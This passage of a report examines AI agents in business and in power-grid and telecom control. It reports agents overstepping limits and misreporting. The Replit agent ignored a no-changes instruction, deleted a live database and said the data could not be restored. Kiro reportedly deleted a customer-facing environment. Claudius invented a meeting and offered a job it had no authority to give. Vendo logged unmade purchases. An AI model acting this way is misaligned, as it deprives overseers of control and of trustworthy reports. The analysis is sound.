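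Telukunta and colleagues argue that the difference between fixed rules and agents matters most when a company approves the software, because only with fixed rules does the company also approve what the software will do. This slightly overstates the advantage of fixed rules, since the software stops only when a case fails one of its checks. If a supplier accidentally bills the same delivery twice under different invoice numbers, and nobody wrote a check for that, the software will pay both invoices. An agent might detect the duplicate. The advantage of the rules is that an auditor can read them and discover that the check is missing.

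A company can combine the two. The agent investigates the mismatch and drafts an explanation, while ordinary code prevents any change of bank details without a clerk's approval. However, the clerk still has to handle the difficult invoices, which may have been the reason the company bought the agent.

### Twenty steps in a row

The agent in this example took only a few steps. A complete purchase, from the first request for quotes to the final payment, might take 20. If each step succeeds with probability p and failures are independent, all n steps succeed with probability pⁿ. At 99 per cent reliability, 20 steps all succeed with probability

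0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82,

so almost one purchase in five contains a mistake. For 99 per cent of purchases to be free of mistakes, each step would have to be 99.95 per cent reliable.

The figure of 82 per cent assumes that failures at different steps are independent, which is pessimistic because failures in real workflows tend to cluster in difficult cases. It is near the bottom of the possible range, which runs from 80 per cent, if no two failures fell on the same purchase, to 99 per cent, if the 1 per cent of failures at each step all fell on the same purchases.

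The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects a mistake. Suppose the system notices a share d of failed steps and retries each of those once, with the same chance of success as before. The probability that a step ends correctly is then

p + (1 − p) × d × p.

With p still at 99 per cent, the results for 20 steps are:

| Share of failures noticed and retried | Chance that all 20 steps end correctly |
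|---|---|
| None | 82% |
| Half | 90% |
| Nine in ten | 98% |
| All | 99.8% |

Good error detection can therefore make a moderately reliable agent quite reliable over a long task. But the agent must be able to retry a failed step safely, and in business workflows it often can't. If a payment request times out, it may be unclear whether the payment went through. A retry could then pay the supplier twice, unless the payment system recognises the second request as a duplicate. Retrying also helps little if the model misread a contract, because it may well misread it the same way again.

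Detecting an agent's errors requires evidence from outside the agent. Before a conference in June 2026, about 25 Fortune editors and reporters ordered supplies through Vendo, an agent from Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that gives AI agents real businesses to run. Lichtenberg reports that Vendo lost track of several orders when dozens of requests arrived at once, and recorded items as bought when they were not. It ordered everything the night before the event, and the goods arrived just in time. Someone checking only the agent's notes would have found nothing wrong, but comparing them with the suppliers' order confirmations would have revealed the problem.

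### Complete jobs

Researchers can give agents complete jobs and count the successes instead of multiplying assumed probabilities. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) tests agents on projects that freelancers had already completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. The agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators judge whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

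In October 2025 the best agent met that standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3 per cent, according to the company's announcement, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each reached about 21 per cent. Agents can therefore do some complete professional jobs, at least of this kind.

The index doesn't measure workflows like the invoice process. Each project ends with a file that somebody inspects, and the agent has no access to a live account or database, so a failure produces nothing worse than a bad drawing or a broken video. The projects also leave out work that requires discussion with the client or a team, and they don't test whether an agent can keep a process running for months. The score also doesn't show whether an agent can tell its good work from its bad, so a company that gave all its projects to the best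 agent would still have to find the 59 per cent that fell short.

### A shop run by a model

In spring 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs tested continuous operation by having a model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes the first phase, which lasted about a month. The shop was a refrigerator with baskets on top and a tablet for payment. Claude Sonnet 3.7, under the name Claudius, had instructions to make a profit and not let its balance fall below zero. It could search the web, email suppliers, set prices and talk to customers on Slack, the office messaging system. It also kept notes, because the shop's full history was too long for it to process at once. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves and, without the model's knowledge, acted as the wholesaler.

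The shop lost money, and its steepest loss came from selling metal cubes for less than they had cost. When a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. For a time it told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25 per cent discount, although they made up nearly all of its customers. After one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced the end of discount codes but was offering them again within days. Anthropic suspected that the model's training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to agree to requests.

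Its records were also unreliable. At one point Claudius claimed to be a person who would deliver goods in a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that explained the confusion, but that meeting never happened.

A second instalment of Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, covers a longer phase with newer models and better tools. The agent could now see what each item had cost and collect payment before ordering. It still could not pay suppliers, so a person checked every purchase. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business expanded to New York and London.

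Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive to impose financial discipline. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent, but the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them, and refunds tripled. It ran on the same underlying model as Claudius, the shopkeeper agent, and shared many of its weaknesses, which is a warning for companies that plan to use one agent to detect another's errors. Anthropic had more success when it in effect restored part of the written process that agents are supposed to make unnecessary, by requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery dates with its research tools before quoting them.

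Some mistakes fell outside any such checklist. Both agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a future delivery of onions, a kind of contract that US law has banned since 1958, until an employee told them it was illegal. Claudius, which had no authority to hire, also offered someone a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Anthropic changed the models, instructions and tools during the experiment, and employees grew tired of trying to trick the shopkeeper, so it is hard to say how much each change contributed to the profits.

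### Larger businesses

By June 2026, Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson doubted that people could run the vending business much better than its agent. He told Fortune that agents do best in simple operations and that the company's shop and café were messier.

The café's results support him. It opened in Stockholm with 300,000 kronor (about $28,000), run by an AI agent called Mona. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Meet Mona, the AI Who Runs a Stockholm Coffee Shop* (2026), it had 18,486 kronor left after less than three months. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs' account of the purchasing. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where the staff thought they would explode. It also bought 22.5 kilograms of canned tomatoes for the sandwiches to avoid having fresh ones spoil.

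In November the café was still unprofitable. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that it had fewer than ten purchases on most days, and that on many days running the model cost at least as much as the café took in. New cafés run by people often lose money too, and the experiment has no such café for comparison, so the losses alone are weak evidence about Mona's management. The egg and tomato orders are better evidence, because both were valid purchases that would have passed a check of price and quantity, but anyone who knew the kitchen would have seen they were useless.

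A well-documented personnel case from August 2026 involves Andon Market, a San Francisco shop run by an AI agent called Luna. Luna had $100,000, a company card and an instruction to make a profit. It chose the stock, set the prices and hired the staff. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one worker arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier but had lost track of it. It issued warnings and arranged extra training, but the lateness continued. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its stored notes for the policy and assess whether the worker was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

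People raised the question of dismissal, reviewed Luna's answer and acted on it, so Luna was a decision-support tool in this case, although Petersson had told Fortune in June that the businesses ran without human decision-makers. Andon Labs is also the workers' legal employer and guarantees their pay, so that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. Petersson thought a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Ordinary attendance software might also have led to an earlier dismissal, because it would have counted the late arrivals and alerted someone.

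### Two deletions in live systems

Mistakes do little harm in the businesses Andon Labs chose, but agents have made more serious ones in software maintenance. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from Replit and posting about it on X. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it ran a command that erased the application's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies. The agent then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin tried anyway and recovered it.

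The agent replied that it had panicked, but the model generated this explanation after the deletion, so it is weak evidence of why the model ran the command. The deletion was possible because Lemkin's ban on changes existed only as an instruction in the conversation, like the refund agent's duty to obtain a "yes", and the agent had permission to alter the live database while it was still developing the application. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. He announced two measures that limit the agent's actions regardless of the model's output: Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones, and it would add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

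The second case is disputed. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a coding agent called Kiro. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that in December 2025 AWS engineers had let Kiro change a system used by customers. By this account, Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and a 13-hour interruption followed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* quotes a senior AWS employee who told the newspaper about at least two outages after engineers let an agent resolve a problem without intervening. The employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

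Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon said the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or manual work. It also called the claim of a second incident at AWS "entirely false", according to Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down*.

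The two accounts of the December interruption are compatible. The access settings explain why Kiro could delete the environment, but not why it chose to. An engineer with the same access could have made the same choice, since engineers routinely delete and rebuild test environments, but most would hesitate to do that in a system that customers were using. The Decoder also reports that the tools had the same permissions as a human operator and that AWS made review by a second engineer mandatory only after the incidents. Reviewers will catch such a change only if they still read what they approve. Without the internal review that AWS reportedly wrote, outsiders can't establish exactly what the engineers asked Kiro to do.

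Ordinary automation caused a worse outage in October 2025, which disrupted many well-known websites and apps. Amazon blamed a bug in its automation software, according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. By AWS's account, two copies of a program that maintains network addresses interfered with each other and left a major database service without a usable address. Engineers could trace that sequence in the code and correct it, but they had no equivalent line to correct in Kiro's case because nobody had written an instruction to delete the environment.

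## Autonomous control in electricity and telecommunications networks

Power grids already rely on automation that follows rules engineers wrote in advance. A grid stores almost no electricity in its wires, so generation has to match consumption second by second, and people are too slow to make most of the adjustments. Telecommunications networks similarly reroute traffic around a broken cable before any employee knows about the break. An AI agent in these networks may therefore take over decisions that a fixed rule has made alone for decades, whereas in an office it usually takes them over from a person.

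Systems that follow fixed rules act without approval, as do some optimisation programs and learned equipment controllers. Assistants built on language models mostly propose actions, although utilities and newspapers often call them "dispatchers" or "commanders". Much of the recent evidence comes from Chinese grid companies and state media, so independent confirmation is important.

### Relays and switches that follow rules

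When a fault occurs on a power line, the protective relay closest to it should trip first, so that as few customers as possible lose their supply. Engineers arrange this with time delays. In one common type of relay, the delay in seconds depends on the current:

t = T × 0.14 / ((I / I₀)^0.02 − 1)

I is the measured current, I₀ is the level above which the relay starts timing, and T is a multiplier the engineer chooses. If the current is five times I₀ and T is 0.1, the relay trips after 0.43 seconds. The next relay towards the power station might have the same I₀ but a T of 0.2, so it would wait 0.86 seconds and trip only if the first relay failed. Nobody could approve a trip in the time available during a fault, but an engineer can calculate these times beforehand.

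After a relay trips, a whole line may be dead even though only a short section is damaged. Switching software then opens the switches on either side of the damage and connects the healthy sections to a neighbouring line. *开关拒动仍能自动隔离 浙江配网“自愈”能力再升级* (朱 and 钱, 2026) describes how this worked in September 2026 on a 10-kilovolt line in Shaoxing, in the Chinese province of Zhejiang. The software tried to open a switch by remote control, but the switch stuck. Older versions would have stopped and waited for staff, but the new one opened switches further from the fault, which isolated a larger section, and carried on.

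The system described in the article is still fixed-rule automation, although State Grid Zhejiang, the utility that produced the article, presents it as intelligent. It has a longer list of prewritten responses, including an order of priority for backup lines if the preferred one doesn't connect. The engineers decided beforehand that cutting off some extra customers was better than leaving the fault connected.

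### Keeping generation and consumption equal

Automatic generation control corrects small imbalances by adjusting the output of power stations. Large grids consist of several areas, each with an operator responsible for its own balance. The operator's computer calculates the area control error (ACE), a single number for how far the area is from doing its share. NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, gives the formula in a 2005 standard. Without a correction for meter error, it is

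ACE = (actual − scheduled interchange) − 10B × (actual − scheduled frequency).

Interchange is the power flowing out of the area to its neighbours, in megawatts. B is the frequency bias setting, a negative number in megawatts per 0.1 hertz, and the factor of 10 converts it to megawatts per hertz.

Suppose an area is exporting 50 megawatts less than scheduled, the frequency is 0.02 hertz too low, and B is −100. Then

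ACE = −50 − 10 × (−100) × (−0.02) = −50 − 20 = −70 megawatts.

The area is 70 megawatts short, so its generation must rise. The software divides the increase among the power stations it controls, sends each a new target, measures the result and recalculates, usually every few seconds. This repeated cycle of measuring and adjusting without waiting for a person is called closed-loop control.

The frequency term keeps an area's control software from cancelling the help its generators give to neighbouring areas. If a power station fails in a neighbouring area, the frequency might drop by 0.02 hertz across the whole grid, and generators everywhere would automatically produce slightly more. If those in our area add 20 megawatts, it exports 20 megawatts more than scheduled, but the frequency term offsets this, so the control error is 20 − 20 = 0. Without that term, the software would calculate a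 surplus of 20 megawatts and cut generation to remove it. *Frequency Response and Frequency Bias Setting Reliability Standard*, from the US energy regulator FERC, quotes NERC's definition of the bias setting, which lists discouraging this kind of withdrawal among the setting's purposes.

Nobody reviews the individual instructions that automatic generation control sends to power plants. NERC's standard measures the results instead. Each area's control error is multiplied by the frequency error every minute, and the standard limits the average over 12 months. A shortfall counts against an area when the frequency is low, but in its favour when the frequency is high, because the grid then has too much power. Anyone with the measurements can repeat the calculation. No comparable formula exists for an AI agent that chooses among many kinds of action.

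The same idea is spreading to much smaller equipment. In Dalian, a port city in north-east China, the main grid and the local networks had separate management systems, so the main control room could neither see nor control most rooftop solar panels. *新一代调度系统护航夏季达沃斯论坛全绿电用能* (张, 孙 and 王, 2026) reports that the utility joined the two systems in June 2026 and extended automatic generation control to groups of small solar and wind installations. The utility's engineer says this has made the grid markedly better at absorbing swings in solar and wind output, but the article gives no measurements.

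### Virtual power plants

A virtual power plant consists of many small batteries, generators or flexible loads that software dispatches together as if they were one plant. Suppose an operator manages 2,000 home batteries, each with 8 kilowatt-hours to spare, and the grid company asks for 6 megawatts for two hours. Each battery has to supply 3 kilowatts. If 200 are offline, the rest deliver only 5.4 megawatts, so the software raises their output to about 3.3 kilowatts each. They can sustain this for the full two hours, which uses 6.7 of each battery's 8 kilowatt-hours.

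The software instructs each battery without anyone approving the instruction. The owners agreed to this when they joined, usually within limits, such as a minimum charge that the battery must keep. Choosing the batteries is an optimisation problem in which the program might look for the cheapest combination that meets the request and stays within every limit. A learned model often supplies the forecasts, such as how much electricity the owners will need that evening.

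China had 470 virtual power plant projects at the end of 2025, which could adjust up to 16.85 gigawatts of demand, according to official figures in 卢's *AI赋能电力 如何更好守住万家灯火* (2026). This maximum doesn't show how often operators use the capacity. Nanwang Zongneng, the energy services business of China Southern Power Grid, took part in 18 rounds of demand response with its pooled loads in 2026, its manager Zhang Li told a conference covered by 经济参考报's *电力如何被调度？* (2026). He said the response equalled 8.3 per cent of the peak load of the local networks involved.

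Zhang also described why small installations are hard to control. Their status doesn't reach the operator, the data are unreliable, commands don't arrive or their results aren't reported back, and the meters needed to calculate payments are missing. An operator who never learns the result of a command cannot correct a shortfall the way the battery example describes.

Some projects that count as virtual power plants also leave the action to people. In Chengdu, drivers manually choose to feed electricity from their cars back to the grid, for 2 or 3 yuan per kilowatt-hour at busy times. Dialogue Earth's *How far can AI improve China's power grid?* describes a virtual power plant in Shanghai that responded to a forecast cold snap by telling a manufacturer to use less power. Reports of "AI dispatch" often include both autonomous actions, such as a signal that switches off a factory's chillers,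 and proposals or requests, such as a message to the factory's manager.

Outside experts are more cautious than the companies. Gao Hongchao, who works on China's national research project on virtual power plants, told Dialogue Earth that the use of AI in them was at a very early stage and had produced few good results. But the same article cites a report that Shenzhen used the technology more than 150 times between 2023 and 2025 to reduce peak demand. Both accounts can be true if most of those reductions relied on ordinary optimisation and contracts, with AI used only for forecasting.

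Zhang Shuwei, an economist at the Draworld Centre think-tank, raised a different objection. If customers want 1,000 kilowatt-hours and only 800 are available, somebody has to go without the other 200, and deciding who is a value judgement that AI doesn't remove. In a virtual power plant, that judgement is made by choosing what the program minimises. A program that minimises total compensation will tend to cut off whoever accepts the least money.

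### A power station and a county grid

*China commissions first smart unmanned control system* (CGTN, December 2025) reports that China Huaneng Group has put a gas-turbine power station in Shanghai under fully automatic control. The system reportedly starts the units, connects them to the grid, follows the required load and shuts them down, all without human intervention. These claims come only from the company and CGTN, a state broadcaster.

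CGTN's report doesn't make clear how much of the system is new. Gas turbines have had automatic start sequences for decades, in which a controller spins the shaft, ignites the fuel and raises the speed in fixed steps. CGTN credits the new system with an "intelligent brain" that anticipates changes and adjusts its control strategies. This could be a learned model that selects actions or a more complete set of written sequences. CGTN reports full compliance with all key operating parameters in test runs, but doesn't say how many runs there were or how long they lasted. Even if the turbine ran "without intervention", people may have been watching and able to stop it.

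Learned control of a narrower process is easier to assess. At the Pingwei coal-fired power station in Anhui province, an AI system controls the cleaning of exhaust gases, including the amount of ammonia injected to remove nitrogen oxides. The Xinhua reporter 卢 gives an "AI self-control rate" of up to 99 per cent. This is presumably the share of operation that the system handles by itself, not a measure of how clean the gas is. A plant operator can check the result with a sensor in the chimney, and too much or too little ammonia does limited harm before someone corrects it.

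State Grid Zhejiang's adaptive dispatch system can take a wider range of actions. The company is testing it in Xinchang, a county with a growing amount of solar power. On sunny days, solar panels can produce more power than their neighbourhood uses, and the surplus flows back from local lines towards the higher-voltage grid. This can raise the voltage too far and overload equipment designed for flow in the other direction. Xinhua's *State Grid Zhejiang pilots adaptive dispatch system to enhance grid regulation* (2026) reports that during such a surge on 12 June 2026, the system issued commands to halt hydropower units and automatically changed how five lines were operated, and the reverse flow stopped.

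In Xinhua's account, the system takes action itself. The evidence for this is stronger for the lines, which it adjusted "automatically", than for the hydropower units, because station staff may have carried out the command to stop. Xinhua doesn't mention whether a dispatcher approved either step or could have cancelled it. Settling the question would require the utility's own record of the commands and approvals. No independent account has appeared.

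The system uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. A grid company can't let a program make thousands of errors on a live network, so this training normally takes place in a simulation. Engineers also have to turn the goal into a reward that covers everything the program should protect, because the program won't learn to protect anything they leave out. For example, they might subtract points for every megawatt of reverse flow and every unnecessary switching operation.

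Xinhua reports, for example, that Xinchang's local consumption rate of renewable energy rose by about 32 per cent in a year. But the hydropower stations that stopped also produce renewable energy. Unless they have reservoirs to save the water for the evening, it flows past idle turbines and the county has only replaced one renewable source with another. Xinhua doesn't explain whether the rate counts lost hydropower, or how much of the rise came from weather and new equipment. Its other figure, a solar forecast accuracy of 97.2 per cent, doesn't measure the quality of the decisions based on the forecasts.

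State Grid Zhejiang plans to expand the system, and AI control is also a national priority. On 1 December 2026, China's energy regulator published a list of 93 pilot uses of AI. *国网浙江电力6个项目入选国家能源局“人工智能+”能源试点项目清单* (徐 and 张, 2026) describes one led by the same company, a control hub for very large city grids that is meant to cover every stage from perception to control. This article also comes from the utility and describes what the hub is meant to do, so it does not show that the hub already operates anything.

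### Autonomy levels in telecommunications

Telecommunications networks have a similar mixture of old and new automation. Where cables are laid in a ring, equipment has long followed a fixed rule to reroute traffic in the other direction within about 50 milliseconds of a break. Newer software adjusts the network when nothing is broken, for example to save electricity.

A mobile phone mast usually transmits on several frequency bands and needs all of them only at busy times. A fixed rule might switch off the extra bands from one to five every morning. A learned controller forecasts the traffic at each mast, moves phones to the remaining bands, switches the others off, and turns them on again if connections deteriorate. It can save more energy than a fixed rule because masts in an office district and near a nightclub are quiet at different hours. Its forecast can also be wrong, for example on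 the night of an unannounced concert. The operator can turn the bands back on within minutes, but that doesn't undo the delay for someone whose emergency call failed in the meantime.

Operators describe such systems with a scale from the TM Forum, an industry association of network operators and their suppliers.

| Level | Who does the work |
|---|---|
| 0 | People operate the network manually |
| 1 | Software carries out repetitive tasks that people have set up |
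| 2 | Software runs closed loops for particular equipment under set conditions |
| 3 | Software also detects changes around it and adjusts part of the network to suit |
| 4 | Software predicts problems and makes decisions across several parts of the network |
| 5 | Software runs all services and all parts of the network throughout their life |

For each task, an assessor checks whether people or systems do the work at each of four stages, which are similar to those of Parasuraman and colleagues. The assessor also checks a fifth item, who sets the intent. At level 4, people still do this, either alone or jointly with systems. In Reed and colleagues' terms, a level 4 network has a good deal of solution autonomy and little goal autonomy.

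However, a single number for a whole company doesn't show how autonomy varies by task. The same network can be at level 4 for saving energy and level 2 for repairing faults. The level also doesn't show which actions take effect without approval, or which of them the operator can reverse. Operators commonly apply the method to their own networks, so an announced level is the company's own claim unless an outsider has checked it.

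Reversing a change can be harder in a communications network than in an office, because engineers may need the network to reach the equipment. In July 2022 an error in a configuration change brought down the network of Rogers, a Canadian operator, affecting more than 12 million customers. Engineers had trouble correcting the error because their remote access depended on the failed network. People made that change, but an agent with the same permissions could cut off the access engineers would need to stop it.

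### Assistants with grand titles

State Grid Jiaxing, another utility in Zhejiang, calls its Qihang assistant a virtual chief dispatcher. China Daily reports that a line tripped on 30 July 2025, a few hours after a typhoon reached the coast, and the human dispatcher on duty, Cai Yunjie, handled it with Qihang's help. The assistant detects anomalies, drafts the tickets that authorise switching, and makes phone calls. China Daily calls it an auxiliary decision-making system and doesn't say whether it runs on a language model.

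Qihang therefore only proposes actions on the grid, although it assigns work orders to staff automatically. The utility says Qihang cut the time needed to find information by 30 per cent and made critical operations over 40 per cent more efficient. The first gain is plausible because the assistant searches several databases at once. The second is harder to interpret because the company does not explain how it measures efficiency.

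The division of labour is clearer in Hangzhou, where the utility introduced an assistant called Guangqing. *电网调度效率提升三倍，供电能力提升近两成 迎峰度夏，杭州来了位AI调度员* (张, 张 and 张, 2026) describes its use in August 2026, on the city's 24th hot day of the summer, when a substation was at risk of overload. Mo Yajun, who heads the control shift, typed in the problem, and the screen showed a map of the load and a plan for moving some of it to other lines. Dispatchers then issued the orders. Mo said this saved at least half an hour over working out the plan by hand.

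The utility also credits Guangqing with an 18.2 per cent rise in supply capacity. An assistant can raise usable capacity by finding a better arrangement of existing lines, but the article doesn't separate that effect from the effect of new equipment. The one thing Guangqing does by itself is text local staff the likely cause of a brief dip in voltage, which can stop sensitive factory machines.

*给千万千瓦级清洁能源基地配上AI“指挥官”* (新华社, 2026) describes an AI "commander", a model for a group of hydro, solar and wind stations on the Yalong River. The model forecasts the river's flow up to 60 days ahead and produces several operating plans within minutes. Zhou Yu, who leads its technical development, said that professionals make the final decision.

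China Southern Power Grid's MegaWatt Yunrui is further from live operation. It plans local networks, including which lines to build and how to connect them. In a July press release, China Southern Power Grid (2026) said that Yunrui had written a complete planning report in 10 minutes at a demonstration in Shanghai. Speed is the only result the release gives. Engineers have months to find mistakes in a plan before they cause harm, but the company cannot easily move a line once it has built it in the wrong place.

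These modest descriptions are more credible than the titles, because a company gains little by understating what its product does. Gao also told Dialogue Earth that AI on China's grids mostly assists with decisions, partly because the law doesn't assign responsibility for its errors. ERCOT, the company that manages 90 per cent of Texas's electricity load, is similarly cautious. Its review *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two current uses of machine learning. One forecasts the charge of batteries and the demand of large flexible consumers, and the other detects unusual market prices. ERCOT regards language models as promising supportive tools that need expert oversight.

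Researchers are nevertheless designing language-model agents that would do more. *新研究提出大模型智能体电网调度框架* (朱, 2026) reports that a team led by Zhu Jizhong at South China University of Technology proposes building trust in such agents gradually, in three stages. The agents would first help with single tasks such as forecasting and accident analysis, then work across several control desks, and finally carry out dispatch from start to finish under human supervision. At every stage, software would restrict their output to a set of safe actions. *Large Language Model-based power dispatch agent* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) still describes the capabilities and challenges of such agents as unclear.

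### From field devices to the office

Engineers often describe an industrial site with the Purdue model, which arranges equipment in levels from the physical process up to the office. The lower levels are operational technology (OT), the hardware and software that monitor or control physical processes. The table shows where the electricity systems fit in the model. Their positions are approximate because the model describes a single site, whereas a dispatch centre supervises thousands.

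| Purdue level | Equipment | Systems that act | Systems that propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors, valves, circuit breakers | None; devices carry out commands | None |
| 1: local controllers | Controllers for one machine or line | Protective relays | None |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and screens for one process | Huaneng's turbine control, Pingwei's gas cleaning | Alarm systems |
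| 3: wider supervision | Systems that oversee a site or region | Generation control, fault switching, Xinchang's dispatch system | Qihang, Guangqing, the Yalong model |
| 4 and 5: office and business networks | Planning, trading and administration | Some virtual power plant software | MegaWatt Yunrui |

Joint guidance on AI in operational technology from the US and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) describes a similar pattern. Machine learning is typically used at levels 0 to 3, and language models at levels 4 and 5, possibly with data copied from the lower levels. Some local controllers already run small, pre-trained models, for example to detect anomalies or balance loads. The guidance strongly advises against letting language models make safety decisions.

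Commands from office computers used to have to pass through a control room before reaching the equipment, which provided some protection. Virtual power plants weaken this protection because their software often runs in an internet-connected data centre and sends instructions directly to batteries and chargers in people's homes. A faulty instruction can then reach thousands of devices at once.

A system's level doesn't show whether it takes action itself. Xinchang's dispatch system and Guangqing both work at level 3 for the same provincial company, which presents both as agents in its publicity. According to published accounts, Xinchang's system changes how lines operate, while Guangqing writes a plan.

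### The alarm that stopped in 2003

A system that only proposes or informs can still contribute to a disaster. On 14 August 2003, a blackout left about 50 million people in the United States and Canada without power. It began in Ohio, in the area of the utility FirstEnergy, whose operators relied on software to alert them when equipment failed.

That software stopped at about 14:14. According to an engineering analysis, *August 14, 2003, Blackout*, it was stuck in an endless loop, and there was no check on whether it was working. FirstEnergy's computer staff didn't know about the problem for at least 40 minutes, until 14:54, and then failed to tell the operators effectively.

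At 15:05 a high-voltage line touched a tree and shut down. Two more lines then shut down the same way. The operators didn't know that any of the three was out of service, and they took no action that might have contained the failure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout*. Other lines had to carry the extra power and became overloaded in turn.

The alarm failure was one of several causes, along with overgrown trees and poor coordination. BTW Media points out that the grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, and that the cascade became uncontrollable only after another hour of losses. In its official report, *Causes of the August 14th Blackout*, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force also criticised FirstEnergy for not routinely using contingency analysis, the program that simulates the loss of further equipment.

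That extra hour makes the case important for decision support. The operators had the authority to act, working controls and, by the standards of a power grid, plenty of time, but they did not know that anything was wrong. An alarm system is normally silent when all is well, so its failure looked the same as normal operation. The investigators found that FirstEnergy had no procedure to keep operators continually aware of whether their monitoring tools were working.

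A language-model assistant could fail in a way that is harder to notice. If it loses its connection to the sensors, it may keep answering questions fluently from old data, and a dispatcher who asks about a line would get a reassuring answer rather than none. Displaying the age of each measurement beside the answer would help, provided ordinary code supplies the timestamp and the model can't omit it.

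Fixed rules also failed to stop the cascade. As it spread, relays disconnected heavily loaded lines that had no fault, because their high current and low voltage matched the relays' settings for a fault. Each relay protected its own line but shifted that line's load onto others.

### Seconds, physical damage and no backup copy

The deadlines are the most obvious difference from office work. When a large power station fails, the other generators slow down, and the frequency falls at a rate of roughly

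(lost power × normal frequency) / (2 × H × generating capacity).

The inertia constant, H, measures the energy stored in the spinning machines as the number of seconds it could supply their full output. If a 50-hertz grid with 50 gigawatts of capacity and an H of 4 seconds loses 2 gigawatts of generation, its frequency falls by 0.25 hertz per second. European grids begin to disconnect customers automatically at about 49 hertz, which this grid would reach in 4 seconds if nothing responded.

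Solar panels and most wind turbines add little of this stored energy. If they replaced half of the spinning machines, H would fall to about 2 and the grid would have two seconds to respond. Long Yun, of China Southern's dispatch centre, told the conference covered by 经济参考报 that this loss of inertia was already making stability harder to maintain. People could never approve each response on that timescale, and a language model that takes several seconds to write an answer is also too slow.

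Other decisions allow much more time. Hangzhou's dispatchers could spend half an hour on a plan before they had the assistant, and network planners have months. So a person has time to check the answer in most of the tasks where language models are most useful. The harder cases are in between, such as Xinchang's surge of solar power, where a dispatcher could perhaps approve one action within a few minutes but not dozens across a county.

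Mistakes on a grid can also destroy equipment. A power station's generator has to turn in step with the grid before it connects. If the breaker closes at the wrong moment, the grid forces the generator into step and can break the shaft. A large transformer that burns out may take more than a year to replace. Engineers therefore install separate devices that block a dangerous command wherever it comes from, much as the online shop's code rejected a payment card that wasn't on the customer's profile.

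Deleted data can often be restored from a copy, as Lemkin's database was, but a power grid can't. After a large blackout, operators have to restart power stations one at a time and reconnect customers in small groups to keep supply and demand equal, which can take days. A dispatcher can close a switch again in seconds, but that doesn't restore a batch of steel that cooled in the furnace or help a patient whose ventilator stopped.

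Liu Youbo, an electrical engineer at Sichuan University, told 卢 in an interview that a model that gives a wrong answer in an office can simply generate another, whereas a plan for a power grid has to pass specialised calculations, simulation and human review. The control centre of Sichuan's utility checks forecasts against other algorithms and similar past days, and an independent system repeats the core calculations for trading and dispatch.

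Such checks are hardest during rare, dangerous weather, when they matter most. Chen Deliang, a climate scientist at Tsinghua University, told 卢 that long heatwaves, droughts and spells with little wind or sun are the most dangerous conditions for the energy system, and that AI is most likely to be wrong in them because the historical data contain few examples. A model with excellent average accuracy can still fail in the one week of the year when the grid has no spare capacity.

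## Permissions, manipulation and failures that spread

Guangqing, the assistant in Hangzhou's control room, needs permission to read the load on the city's power lines so it can draft a plan, but it doesn't need permission to operate switches, because a dispatcher issues the orders. Most decision-support tools likewise have permission only to read, and the person who accepts their advice acts on it through their own login. An agent that acts without such a person needs its own permissions to act, and the scope of those permissions limits how much harm it can do when it makes a mistake or an outsider manipulates it.

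### Roles made for employees

Companies usually grant permissions by role. A purchasing role, for example, might cover supplier records, contracts, orders and payments up to a certain amount. Roles are broader than any one day's work requires so that employees don't have to keep asking the IT department for new permissions. The excess usually does little harm when a person holds it. A buyer who can open every contract in the archive doesn't have time to read them all, and colleagues might notice someone trying.

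These restraints barely apply to an agent. It may use any permission that helps it finish a task, as Amazon's Kiro reportedly did with those of a human operator, and it can do so thousands of times an hour. It also reads messages from strangers all day. When an employee leaves, HR tells IT to close the account, but a company may forget an agent whose project has ended and leave its access open.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, the five-country guidance of May 2026, gives two ordinary examples of excessive permissions: a calendar bot that can see everyone's meetings, not just the requesting user's, and an email assistant that can write to any inbox. A misunderstood request can cause trouble in such systems even without an attack.

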